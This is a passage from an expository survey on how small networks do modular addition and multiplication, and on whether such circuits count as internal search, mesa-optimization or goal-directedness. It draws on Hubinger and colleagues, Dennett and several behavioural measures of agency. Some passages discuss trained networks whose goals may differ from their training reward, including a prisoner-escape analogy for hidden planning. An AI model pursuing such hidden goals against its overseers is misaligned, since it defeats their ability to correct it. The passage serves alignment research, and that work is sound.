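| 2 | −0.5 | −0.47 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.62 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.62 | −1 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0.22 | 0.75 |

The false peaks stay below the true one, so the network still outputs the right answer, and larger weights widen the gap between the peaks as much as needed.

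He and colleagues took the trained network and replaced the function that its neurons apply to their input. With absolute values, squares or fourth powers, the network still answered every pair correctly. When the neurons passed their input on unchanged or cubed it, accuracy fell to about 4 percent, which is chance for 23 possible answers. Only the functions that worked have an even part, a component that has the same value at $x$ and $-x$. This supports the theory, in which the odd part of the neurons' response cancels along with the noise.

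### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat the clock and the pizza as versions of one template, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, rather than as different algorithms. By this theorem, a whole number from 0 to 14 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. A prime such as 113 has no factors to use in this way, but waves provide an approximate substitute. A wave of frequency 14 narrows the answer down to the right one and a few evenly spaced alternatives, such as those off by 8 or 16. Another frequency leaves a different set, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

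In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later studied all the neurons that belong to one frequency as a group. They compared hundreds of circuits and concluded that networks with constant attention and those with trainable attention implement the same algorithm through equivalent representations.

Part of this disagreement is about how finely to describe an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits can compute the waves very differently, much as two compilers can turn one program into different machine code. The distinction still matters at that finer level because it predicts which inputs will be difficult for a network.

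### Multiplication and images

The same method can handle multiplication if the network first relabels the numbers. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3, starting from exponent 0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Every number except zero is therefore a power of 3, and its exponent is called its discrete logarithm. Multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. For $3 \times 5$, the exponents 1 and 5 add up to 6. The powers repeat every six steps, so exponent 6 is the same as exponent 0, and the answer is 1. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

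In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) found this structure in a transformer that multiplies modulo 113. Earlier researchers had reported that such networks use all frequencies at once, which made their method look unlike the one for addition. Nguyen also found no dominant frequencies when the numbers were in their usual order, and none of the 512 neurons responded mainly to one frequency. After Nguyen reordered the numbers by discrete logarithm, four frequencies stood out and 496 neurons were each tuned to a single frequency. The result held for ten primes between 59 and 113, and for about 80 percent of random starting points at 113. Nguyen reports no ablations, so the evidence that the network relies on these waves is weaker than for addition.

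Nguyen left out zero, and modulo a prime every other number has an inverse, a number that multiplies with it to give 1. Modulo a composite number, some nonzero numbers have no inverse, and multiplying by them loses information. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, using the modulus $165 = 3 \times 5 \times 11$. They explain the network by sorting the numbers into classes according to the largest factor each shares with the modulus. Modulo 6, for example, 2 and 4 form one class. Neither has an ordinary inverse, but 4 acts as 1 within the class, because $4 \times 2 = 8$ leaves remainder 2 and $4 \times 4 = 16$ leaves remainder 4. The class therefore has its own inverses and its own waves. They propose that the network first identifies the class of the product and then scores the answers within that class.

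Several observations fit this proposal. A few frequencies account for more than 94 percent of the wave energy in the number weights of each of the five larger classes, and one attention head responds differently to different classes. The predicted scores account for 71 to 99 percent of the variation in the logits. The fit is worst for the largest class, the numbers that have ordinary inverses, so something else must be contributing there. Chen and colleagues describe their evidence as only correlational.

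Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, found the addition circuit in a diffusion model, which produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the model received pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum. When each letter always had the same picture, the model used four frequencies, and the identities for $\cos \omega_k(a+b)$ and $\sin \omega_k(a+b)$ accounted for 87 to 96 percent of the variation in the relevant activations.

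With 256 handwritten versions of each letter, the original design failed to generalize. Kim and colleagues added a layer before attention. This layer grouped drawings of the same letter together, and the model then reached 94 percent accuracy on pairs it had not seen. To test when the arithmetic takes place, they replaced the unfinished picture partway through the 50 drawing steps with an equally noisy picture of a wrong letter. If they did this early, the model could still turn it into the right letter. From step 20 onward it never did, and only removed the noise from the wrong letter. The waves faded from its activations at about the same point.

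## Whether the addition circuit performs a search

The addition circuit finishes by scoring all 113 possible answers and outputting the one with the highest score, which matches the formula for an ideal optimizer. The 113 answers are the options, the logit is the objective, and the scores determine the output, so the circuit seems to meet all three parts of the 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues. A search can score all its options at once, as the circuit does, rather than one by one. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski treats a filter that accepts or rejects options as the most basic kind of selection. He also describes an extreme case in which evaluation takes so little computation that a system can check every option and output the best one. The circuit looks like an example of that case.

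### The sum comes before the scores

Whether the scoring is a search depends on how much of the computation it performs. Nanda and colleagues found that the network has already computed the sum, in the form of angles, before any candidate answer $c$ enters the calculation. At frequency 41, for example, one weighted total of the neurons' activity is approximately $44.8\cos\omega_{41}(a+b)$, which depends on $a$ and $b$ but not on $c$. The output weights then turn these "already-computed values" into scores.

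There are ten such totals. If they were exact, the cosine and sine at a single frequency would be enough to recover the sum without scoring any candidates. For $3+5$ at frequency 14, the cosine and sine give the dial position $14 \times 8 = 112$. Multiplying by 105 undoes the multiplication by 14, because $14 \times 105 = 1{,}470$ leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 113. Multiplying the position by 105 gives $112 \times 105 = 11{,}760$, which leaves a remainder of 8, the correct sum. The trained network's totals are slightly noisy, so combining five frequencies is more reliable, but the totals contain the sum either way.

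The scoring converts this result to the format the task requires. If the programmers had trained the network to output a point on the circle instead of 113 scores, it could have done the same addition and stopped one step earlier.

The last step compares a stored pattern for each answer with the pattern for $a+b$. This could be called a search through a list, but the comparisons only find the label of a number that the earlier layers have already worked out. John Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) gives a similar example, in which the comparisons provide new information. To find the heaviest rock in a pile that does not exceed a reference weight, a person could weigh all the rocks, enter the masses in a spreadsheet, and compare each with the reference. The person learns something from these comparisons because nobody knew beforehand which rock would match.

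The scores also don't guide any further computation. A single matrix multiplication produces all 113 scores, and none depends on another. They are the network's final output, so no later layer could use them to evaluate the promising answers further.

Scoring every option and outputting the highest is not enough to make a network an optimizer. An image classifier does this with its labels, and Hubinger and colleagues reject the conclusion that all classifiers are optimizers. The addition network also produces 113 scores early in training, when it has only memorized its training pairs, and the 2019 definition excludes stored answers. Choosing the highest score is a feature of the output format, and almost any computation could come before it.

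### Two programs with the same outputs

Two short programs show the difference between calculating a sum and searching for it:

```
direct(a, b):
    return (a + b) mod p

trial(a, b):
    for c = 0, 1, ..., p - 1:
        if (c - a) mod p = b:
            return c
```

For $p=7$, $a=3$ and $b=5$, the direct program adds the numbers and returns 1. The trial program starts with $c=0$, gets a remainder of 4 where it needs 5, and moves on to $c=1$, which passes. With $p=113$, the trial program tests 57 candidates on average. It fits Newell and Simon's (1976) description of problem solving, in which a system generates possible solutions one after another until one passes the test that defines the problem.

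The programs give the same output for all 12,769 pairs, so nobody could tell from a complete record of the answers which program produced it. They can differ on other inputs. If $b$ is 120, the direct program returns the same answer as for $b=7$, but the trial program rejects every candidate and returns nothing, because no remainder after division by 113 can equal 120. Hubinger warned about this kind of divergence on AXRP, but here it comes from a detail of the code. If the programmer had reduced $b$ modulo $p$ before the test, the programs would agree for every pair of whole numbers, even though only the trial program searches.

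The formula for the circuit's scores can't settle the question either, because it is possible to rewrite it in the style of the trial program:

$$\cos\omega_k(a+b-c) = \cos\big(\omega_k(c-a) - \omega_k b\big)$$

The right-hand side subtracts $a$ from a candidate and compares the result with $b$. A network that worked this way would produce identical scores, but it would first have to compute $c-a$ separately for each of the 113 candidates. Nanda and colleagues instead found $a+b$ in the network's activations. This evidence puts the circuit in the same group as the direct program.

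### Elimination and descent

Linear equations are a harder case, because people often do treat solving them as an optimization problem. Take the system

$$2x + y = 5, \qquad x + 3y = 10$$

Elimination, the method taught in schools, subtracts half of the first equation from the second. This leaves $2.5y = 7.5$, so $y = 3$ and $x = 1$. Descent starts from a guess and measures how badly it fails:

$$E(x,y) = (2x+y-5)^2 + (x+3y-10)^2$$

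It then moves the guess a little in the direction that lowers $E$ fastest, and repeats. With a starting guess of zero for both unknowns and a step size of 0.05, the first steps are:

| Step | $x$ | $y$ | Error $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 125 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.375 | 2.875 | 0.39 |

Further steps approach $x=1$, $y=3$. Both methods lead to the point where $E$ is smallest, so an observer could describe either as minimizing $E$. Only descent makes guesses and uses their errors to find better ones.

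Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, defines search as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best. He counts gradient descent as a central example, but calling elimination a search seemed "quite strange" to him, because elimination computes the solution without evaluating any possibilities. In the discussion below the post, Wentworth replied that gradient descent also does almost none of its work by directly evaluating options. Its efficiency comes from the slope, which gives the direction of the next step.

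The addition circuit resembles elimination. It applies fixed identities to its inputs and never holds a provisional sum that it later corrects. Restating addition as an optimization problem, such as finding the $c$ closest to $a+b$, doesn't change how the circuit solves it.

Solving an optimization problem is also different from acting on the world to bring something about. Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, draws this distinction in *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019). A program that solves linear optimization problems is an optimizer in the computational sense, but we can't infer from this how it affects its surroundings. A simple learning agent that stores a value for each action in a table can push its environment steadily in one direction without running an optimization algorithm internally. The addition circuit is neither kind of optimizer. The trial program and descent are optimizers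 only in the computational sense, so a system can clearly perform internal search without being an agent with plans for the world.

### What rival accounts imply for the adder

The trial program and descent are easy to recognize as searches because they hold candidate solutions. According to *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022), familiar examples such as game-tree search all generate candidates, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to refine the set under consideration. The addition circuit does not refine a set of candidates, so it does not fit this pattern.

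NicholasKees and janus also consider a much broader description of search, in which a process shrinks a large space of possibilities to one that meets some criterion. If the space has $2^N$ members, the process does $N$ bits of optimization. By that measure, the addition circuit, the direct program and a table of stored answers each do $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits. They then ask where the bits come from. In the addition circuit, the source is arithmetic identities that training built into the weights.

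Their post contains a better argument for calling the circuit a search. People often search over constraints instead of comparing complete solutions. A chess player, for example, may look for threats, because any good plan has to deal with them and each threat rules out many moves at once. The frequencies in the addition circuit resemble these constraints, since each one counts for some answers and against others, and the right answer is the one they all count for. However, a player finds different threats in different positions and uses them to decide what to examine next, while the circuit applies the same five frequencies to every pair of numbers, and no frequency's result affects which others it uses.

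Demski contrasts selection with control. A selection process can try any of its options and get feedback on each. A controller, such as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world and uses its sensors to steer. The addition circuit is not a controller, because it receives no feedback from an environment. Its last step resembles a one-pass filter, so that step is at most a trivial form of selection. The rest of the circuit is closer to Demski's example of a guided missile that may represent its target but still computes its course from explicit formulas, which Demski would not count as selection.

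Alex Flint's account in *The ground of optimization* concerns recovery from disturbance. His example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it runs, it still converges to the right answer. Gradient descent on the linear equations also recovers, but elimination produces a wrong solution if someone changes a coefficient halfway through. The addition circuit doesn't recover either. If someone replaced its ten totals with those for a different sum, the output weights would score that other sum highest. Flint says that a feed-forward network that identifies faces is not an optimizing system, and the addition transformer is also feed-forward.

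Flint's definition can classify the same arithmetic differently if it runs inside a loop. The diffusion model that Kim and colleagues studied adds using the same identities as the transformer, but early in its run it could recover after a wrong letter was swapped in, somewhat like one of Flint's optimizing systems. The definition therefore cannot show whether the arithmetic itself involves search.

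In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) objects to treating search as the generation and rejection of complete candidates. The post defines general-purpose search by its input, a problem or goal from a fairly broad range, and its output, a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store looks for a free time in their calendar, then for a store near wherever they will be, and then remembers that frozen food has to go straight home. They settle one constraint at a time and leave the other details for later, rather than imagining hundreds of complete trips.

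One could read the pair $(a,b)$ as the problem "find the $c$ for which $c-a$ equals $b$", in which case the circuit solves 12,769 problems. A commenter on Vendrov's post made a similar objection, that Wentworth's description seemed to include even lookup tables. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. This probably excludes the adder too, since all its problems have the same form, but "fairly broad" is not a precise boundary. Elimination is harder to exclude because it solves linear systems of every kind. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's post, thought the definition might include matrix inversion, a closely related method, which he preferred to call a powerful heuristic. In Sourbut's view, a system searches when it evaluates whether the method suits the problem.

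The table applies each account to the four procedures. The entries for the addition circuit and the trial program are inferences from the definitions.

| Account | Addition circuit | Trial program | Elimination | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates, evaluation and refinement (NicholasKees and janus) | No | Partly, since failures only remove candidates | No | Yes |
| Selection (Demski) | At most a one-pass filter | Yes | No | Yes |
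| Recovery from disturbance (Flint) | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| General problem solving (johnswentworth) | No | Only if the test can vary | Disputed | Yes, if the objective can vary |

The trial program counts upward, so it recovers from only some changes to $c$. It still finds the answer if someone resets $c$ to zero, but not if someone moves $c$ past the answer. Even the entries for descent are open to dispute, since NicholasKees and janus note that people disagree about whether the gradient descent used in training counts as search.

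### Retargetability

Wentworth considers retargetability the key property of general-purpose search. A system is retargetable if changing only the part that specifies its objective lets it pursue a different one. For example, the same route-finding program can find a way from Los Angeles to Seattle or to Sacramento. Retargetability also helps within a single search. To find a route to Seattle, the program can first use the same method to find routes to places in between.

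NicholasKees and janus conclude that a search that works for many targets must take the target as an input, rather than have it built into the rest of the machinery. An investigator might therefore find one module that searches and another that supplies the target. They expect some of this structure even in a system trained for a single target, if it breaks its problem into parts that have their own targets.

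The trial program is easy to adapt to a different task. If a programmer replaces the test "$c-a$ leaves remainder $b$" with "$c \times a$ leaves remainder $b$", the program divides its inputs instead of adding them. For $p=7$, $a=3$ and $b=5$, it returns 4, because $4 \times 3 = 12$ leaves a remainder of 5. The loop that generates the candidates stays the same. The direct program has no such test to replace, so a programmer who wants it to divide has to supply a method for dividing.

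The addition circuit can be changed to compute other functions. Shifting the output weights by one place would make it return $a+b+1$. In the idealized algorithm, the middle of the circuit adds any two angles, whatever numbers they stand for. Someone could therefore make the circuit multiply, like the transformer that Nguyen analyzed, by replacing the input and output tables so that each nonzero number sits at the position of its discrete logarithm.

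These edits show that the circuit has reusable parts, but they don't retarget a search. Whoever turns the adder into a multiplier must already know how to express multiplication as addition and put that knowledge into the new tables. Retargeting the trial program only requires stating what a correct answer looks like, because the program then finds the answer. No part of the adder contains such a statement.

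However, a system can be retargetable without performing a search. Turning a thermostat's dial changes only its target, and Vendrov uses the thermostat as the main example of something that does not search. Flint's definition of retargetability does not require search either. He calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change makes it converge just as reliably on a different target. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable because changing a few memory cells can make it move the vase somewhere else. A ball rolling into a valley is not retargetable, and a tree is in between because growing leaves of a different shape would require changing the genes in all its cells.

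### A checklist for other networks

The following checklist combines these accounts, but none of the writers proposes it as a definition. Each item describes something an investigator could look for inside a network.

| Question | Addition circuit | Trial program | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system represent candidates? | Only as stored output patterns | Yes, one at a time | Yes, as a changing guess |
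| Does it evaluate them? | It scores them after finding the sum | Yes, by a pass-or-fail test | Yes, by error and slope |
| Do the evaluations affect later steps? | No | Yes, they stop or continue the loop | Yes, they determine the next guess |
| Is the objective separable and retargetable? | No | Yes, in the test | Yes, in the error function |

The writers disagree about what counts as a candidate. Someone who looks only for complete solutions could miss a search over threats, subproblems or parts of a plan. It is also unclear how much evaluation a search needs. Vendrov, who regards search as a matter of degree, guesses that people directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities when solving a problem, and considers such reasoning "not very search-like". Wentworth, by contrast, treats human planning as a model case of search.

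Feedback is the most disputed item. The 2019 definition requires the scores to determine which option the system selects, but it does not require several rounds. A system that predicted the outcomes of ten plans, scored them all once and chose the best would meet that definition. One round of evaluation is also enough under Vendrov's definition. Unlike the adder's scores, this system's scores would add information that it did not already have.

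Separability and retargetability are also distinct requirements. Hubinger and colleagues require the system to represent its objective explicitly, but they do not require that anyone be able to swap that objective for another. They also say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, which is the kind that worries them. A network could therefore fail most of the checklist and still pose a different kind of risk.

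To look for any of these items inside a trained network, researchers often train a probe, a small model that tries to predict some feature from the network's activations. NicholasKees and janus give the example of probes that predict "king safety" from the activations of AlphaZero, a chess program. Such a probe might instead be detecting something correlated with king safety, such as the number of pieces on the board. Even an accurate probe does not establish that the network uses the feature. Changing the activations and observing the effect is a stronger test, although it is hard to alter one feature without disturbing others. A failed probe is only weak evidence against search, because the network may represent its candidates in a form the probe can't detect.

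## Describing any network as if it pursued a goal

An observer who cannot read a network's weights can still describe the network as if it pursued a goal. Such a description may predict the outputs very well, but this does not establish that the network represents the goal internally. The philosopher Daniel Dennett worked out when such descriptions are useful, and several attempts to measure goals from behavior build on his account.

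### The intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the observer follows the program and assumes that every part works as designed. The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. An opponent could still take the intentional stance, which means working out the most rational move given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the information the machine has, and expecting the machine to make that move.

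In this early account, the choice of stance is purely practical. One person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when reprogramming it, and the physical stance when repairing it. Dennett claims only that attributing beliefs and desires to the computer helps to predict its moves, not that it really has them.

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance reliably yields many predictions of its behavior. He then raises the objection that this standard would make everything an agent. The lectern in the lecture room, for example, could be treated as a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put.

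Dennett replies that attributing desires to the lectern gives us no predictive power that we lacked before. We already knew that it would not move, and chose its beliefs and desires to match. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to make a prediction.

This seems to make whether a system has goals depend on the observer's limits. An engineer can predict a thermostat without attributing goals to it, and beings who could track every particle could predict humans in the same way. Dennett answers that these beings would still miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market. Someone who computed each movement separately would not see what they have in common. Dennett holds that we can choose whether to adopt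 the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

Dennett also treats the thermostat as a barely interesting case. It has so few connections to the world that the same mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its internal states have little to tie them to temperature. As a device gains more ways to sense and act, fewer interpretations fit it. The addition network is similar to the thermostat because its inputs are arbitrary symbols. With different input and output tables, the middle of its circuit would perform multiplication instead of addition.

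### A goal that fits every function

The lectern example has an exact mathematical counterpart. Let $f(x)$ be the output that a network produces for input $x$, and define a utility function that gives 1 to this output and 0 to every other:

$$U_f(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = f(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Then, for every input,

$$f(x) = \arg\max_y U_f(x, y)$$

The network perfectly maximizes $U_f$, whatever $f$ is. For the addition network, $U_f$ assigns 1 to the correct sum. A network that has only memorized its training pairs gets most other sums wrong, but it still perfectly maximizes its own utility function, as does a network that always outputs zero.

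There are $113^{12{,}769}$ possible functions from pairs of numbers to answers modulo 113, and each has its own $U_f$. Learning that a network maximizes *some* utility function therefore rules out none of these functions. Specifying which utility function it maximizes takes as much information as specifying its answers directly, which is about 87,000 bits for a function with no regularities.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a broader result that covers systems with random behavior and systems whose responses depend on their history. In their framework, an interpretation consists of an imagined environment and a success event, and it fits a system if the system's behavior gives the highest possible chance that success occurs at least once. Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For instance, if success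 is impossible, all behavior is equally good. An interpretation can fit one system uniquely only if that system is deterministic, and every deterministic system, including a lookup table, has an interpretation that fits it uniquely.

Hubinger and colleagues address this problem with the behavioral objective, the goal that a system appears to pursue. They define it as the result of perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers an objective that would explain a system's behavior. They write that even bricks and bottle caps arguably have one. A bottle cap's is to behave like a bottle cap, which it achieves in any situation, and they call this kind of objective "neither interesting nor useful" to know. They expect a true optimizer's behavioral objective to be more meaningful, because a system that selects its outputs by an internal objective should appear to push the world in a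 consistent direction.

Saying that a network "wants to output $a+b$ modulo $p$" predicts nothing beyond saying that it "outputs $a+b$ modulo $p$", since both statements give the same answer for every pair of numbers. The word "wants" would add something if it led us to expect the network to reach the sum by another route when the usual one was blocked. But when Nanda and colleagues removed the ten wave patterns between the neurons and the logits, the network did worse than guessing. Even if this removed only the network's ability to add and left its desire intact, a desire with no effect on the output would predict nothing. A description of the pizza method, by contrast, predicts which pairs of numbers will be hardest for a network that uses it.

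### Barnett's case for a wider definition

The trivial utility function is a good reason to define optimizers by their internal structure, but a strict structural definition can exclude too much. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett questions whether humans meet the 2019 definition. He suggests that the brain relies mostly on heuristics, usually considering no more than three or four possible actions, and doubts that it compares even those against an explicit objective. Yet humans are dangerous, so a system can be dangerous without meeting the definition.

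In the discussion below the post, Barnett considers a definition based on the intentional stance. A trained network would count as a mesa-optimizer if it made sense to interpret it as pursuing goals, whether or not it searched internally. Those goals could still differ from the training objective, so the original worry would still apply. One of the 2019 paper's writers was sympathetic, and was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers but wanted to keep the claim that a system's goals generally differ from the reward that shaped it.

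Another commenter defended the concern with explicit optimization by comparing three prisoners. One thinks about escape all day, one would leave only through an open door, and one lives normally but spends an hour a day planning a breakout. Psychologically, the last prisoner resembles the second, but a prison architect has to treat him like the first. Likewise, a network could rely mostly on heuristics and still be dangerous because of a small amount of search. This is a fair objection to requiring that optimization explain everything a system does, but it does not address Barnett's other point that a network might cause the same harm with no search at all.

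Barnett also saw where the wider definition stops being useful. In a later exchange about agents made of if-then rules, he pointed out that one could describe a calculator as maximizing the probability of whatever outputs its source code produces. Stating that objective would require writing out the source code, and calling the calculator a maximizer would explain nothing more. The same applies to the addition network. A definition based on the intentional stance therefore needs a test to separate useful goals from trivial ones, and several researchers have tried to supply one.

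### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best actions for reaching it. If $M_d$ is the probability that the device descriptions together give to the observed actions, and $M_g$ is the same for the agent descriptions, then with equal starting odds

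$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The test used a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the last move and whatever was directly ahead. Each agent description had one of the four balloons as its goal. The scores below are negative log probabilities, so the lower score in each row marks the better explanation.

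| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The results mostly match intuition. The slow path still looks like an agent's because the blue balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. However, whether a system counts as an agent depends on which descriptions the observer allows. On another path, the system headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. Describing it as a device scored 64.5, as an agent with a single fixed goal 92.1, and as an agent that could switch goals 30.3. Lower scores are better, so the system counts as an agent only if the observer allows agents that can switch goals.

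For a fixed rule such as modular addition, the answer depends on how the method weighs simplicity. In the general version, a description that takes $\ell$ bits gets a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$. Stating the goal "output the sum" takes about as many bits as stating the rule "add", so the two explanations would roughly tie. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the same knife edge. They also note that in one variant everything might look like an agent, because agent descriptions get their optimization for free, and they suggest weighting goals by $2^{-2\ell}$ to compensate. If the adder's rule and its goal each took $\ell$ bits, and these were the only two explanations, the probability of "agent" would then be

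$$\frac{2^{-2\ell}}{2^{-2\ell} + 2^{-\ell}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{\ell}}$$

which for 20 bits is about one in a million.

A high score for "agent" would not show that a network searches internally either. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. This network can play well without the full program's tree search. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is very short. The intentional stance is therefore useful for this network, even though the network is entirely reactive. The stance is less useful for the adder because researchers have found a short description of what the adder does.

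### Changing what the outputs do

Another approach is to change the consequences of a system's actions and see whether its behavior changes too. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use causal models to make this idea precise in *Discovering Agents*. Their summary post of the same name describes agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects on the world.

The main example is a mouse on an icy floor with cheese to its left or right. If the ice gets more slippery or the cheese is more often on the left, the mouse changes how it chooses. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to reduce the flow through a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider.

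The method represents each such fact about the world, including the mouse's own policy, as a "mechanism" variable. To test whether one mechanism responds to another, an experimenter changes the second and holds the rest fixed. To identify the mouse's ultimate goal, the experimenter also cuts causal links. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

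The trained adder fails this test. Suppose someone connects its output to a lock that opens only for the correct sum, then changes the lock so that it opens only for $a+b+1$. With its weights fixed, the network keeps giving the old answers. Retraining it after the lock changes will change the answers, but then the system that adapts is the training process together with the network, so an experimenter has to decide in advance which system to test. A network that plans could also fail if nothing in its input revealed the change, just as the mouse adapts only if it knows about the ice.

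A related difficulty is deciding what counts as a mechanism. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows that the mouse example has the same causal structure whether or not the modeler labels some variables as mechanisms. The earlier algorithm finds an agent only in the version with the labels. MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

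MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function than by guessing at random. To avoid assuming that the system is perfect, they consider imperfect maximizers of every level of competence. For a single decision $d$ in situation $s$, these have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(s,d)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta U(s,d')}}$$

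where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent pursuit of $U$. The goal-directedness of the actual policy $\pi$ is then

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

with $n$ the number of possible actions. MEG is short for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time scores $-0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$. One that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure counts any systematic relation to the goal.

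A larger experiment used optimal policies in a grid with a cliff and widened the goal area from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal. When a neural network was used to find the utility function that best explained the same policies, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained them better than the true goal.

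MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the trivial utility function is a problem for their measure too. If the set of allowed utility functions is broad enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. For the adder, the maximum is $\log 113 \approx 4.73$, and a network that always outputs zero would get the same score. They therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces, and instead define goals over other variables, such as later states of the world. They also prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect.

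With this remedy, the adder's score depends on what its output is connected to. If the output has no effect on the chosen variables, the score is zero. If the output is connected to the lock that opens for the correct sum, the network scores 4.73 for the goal of opening it. If someone then changes the lock to require $a+b+1$, the network never opens it, and the score falls to $\log 113 - \log 112 \approx 0.009$. The network is the same in all three cases. The measure describes how a system's behavior relates to its surroundings, and it cannot show whether the system contains an objective. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing a system under deliberate changes could separate real goals from accidental ones, and that reverse-engineering its algorithm could have advantages over behavioral measures.

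### Later doubts and combined tests

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They argue that every method presupposes a list of distinct goals, while real goals can be specified in any amount of detail. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. Similarly, we could describe the adder as trying to output the sum, to give the sum the largest logit, or to open a lock, and its answers would fit all three descriptions. Rajcic and Søgaard extend the criticism to methods that look inside networks, including one that trains a classifier to recognize goal-directedness from activations. Such a classifier depends on someone first choosing which example systems count as goal-directed.

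For Rajcic and Søgaard, a score therefore indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. This criticism has limited force, because fit can still be a matter of fact. Once an observer has chosen the variables and the candidate goal, MEG has a definite value. Dennett similarly holds that the success of the intentional stance is objective even though adopting it is a choice. The criticism does count against reading a high score as the discovery of one particular goal inside a network.

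A more recent paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), combines behavioral and internal evidence. It starts with ordinary capability tests, because an agent may fail at a task for lack of ability rather than lack of the goal. The researchers then altered the agent's environment and gave it tasks with several goals. The agent coped with changes that left the difficulty the same and with goals that were only steps toward another goal. Harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals did affect it. The researchers also trained probes to test whether the agent's activations contained information relevant to its goal before and after it reasoned.

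A fixed rule could pass many of these tests if it covered the altered environments. The addition network would do well on pairs that were not in its training data, but it would fail if someone changed what the symbols meant. A probe would easily find goal-relevant information in it, because its activations contain the sine and cosine of the angle for $a+b$. Finding a task's answer inside a network therefore does not rule out direct calculation. Evidence of search would have to include alternatives that the network evaluated but did not select.

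## Handling unfamiliar inputs without internal search

The addition network answers correctly for pairs that were not in its training data, but it has seen both numbers of each pair in other training pairs. When it trains on 30 percent of the addition table, each number appears in roughly 70 training pairs. Researchers call this in-distribution generalization because the test inputs are similar in kind to the training inputs. Out-of-distribution generalization means handling kinds of input that training did not cover, such as new facts, larger mazes or longer sequences.

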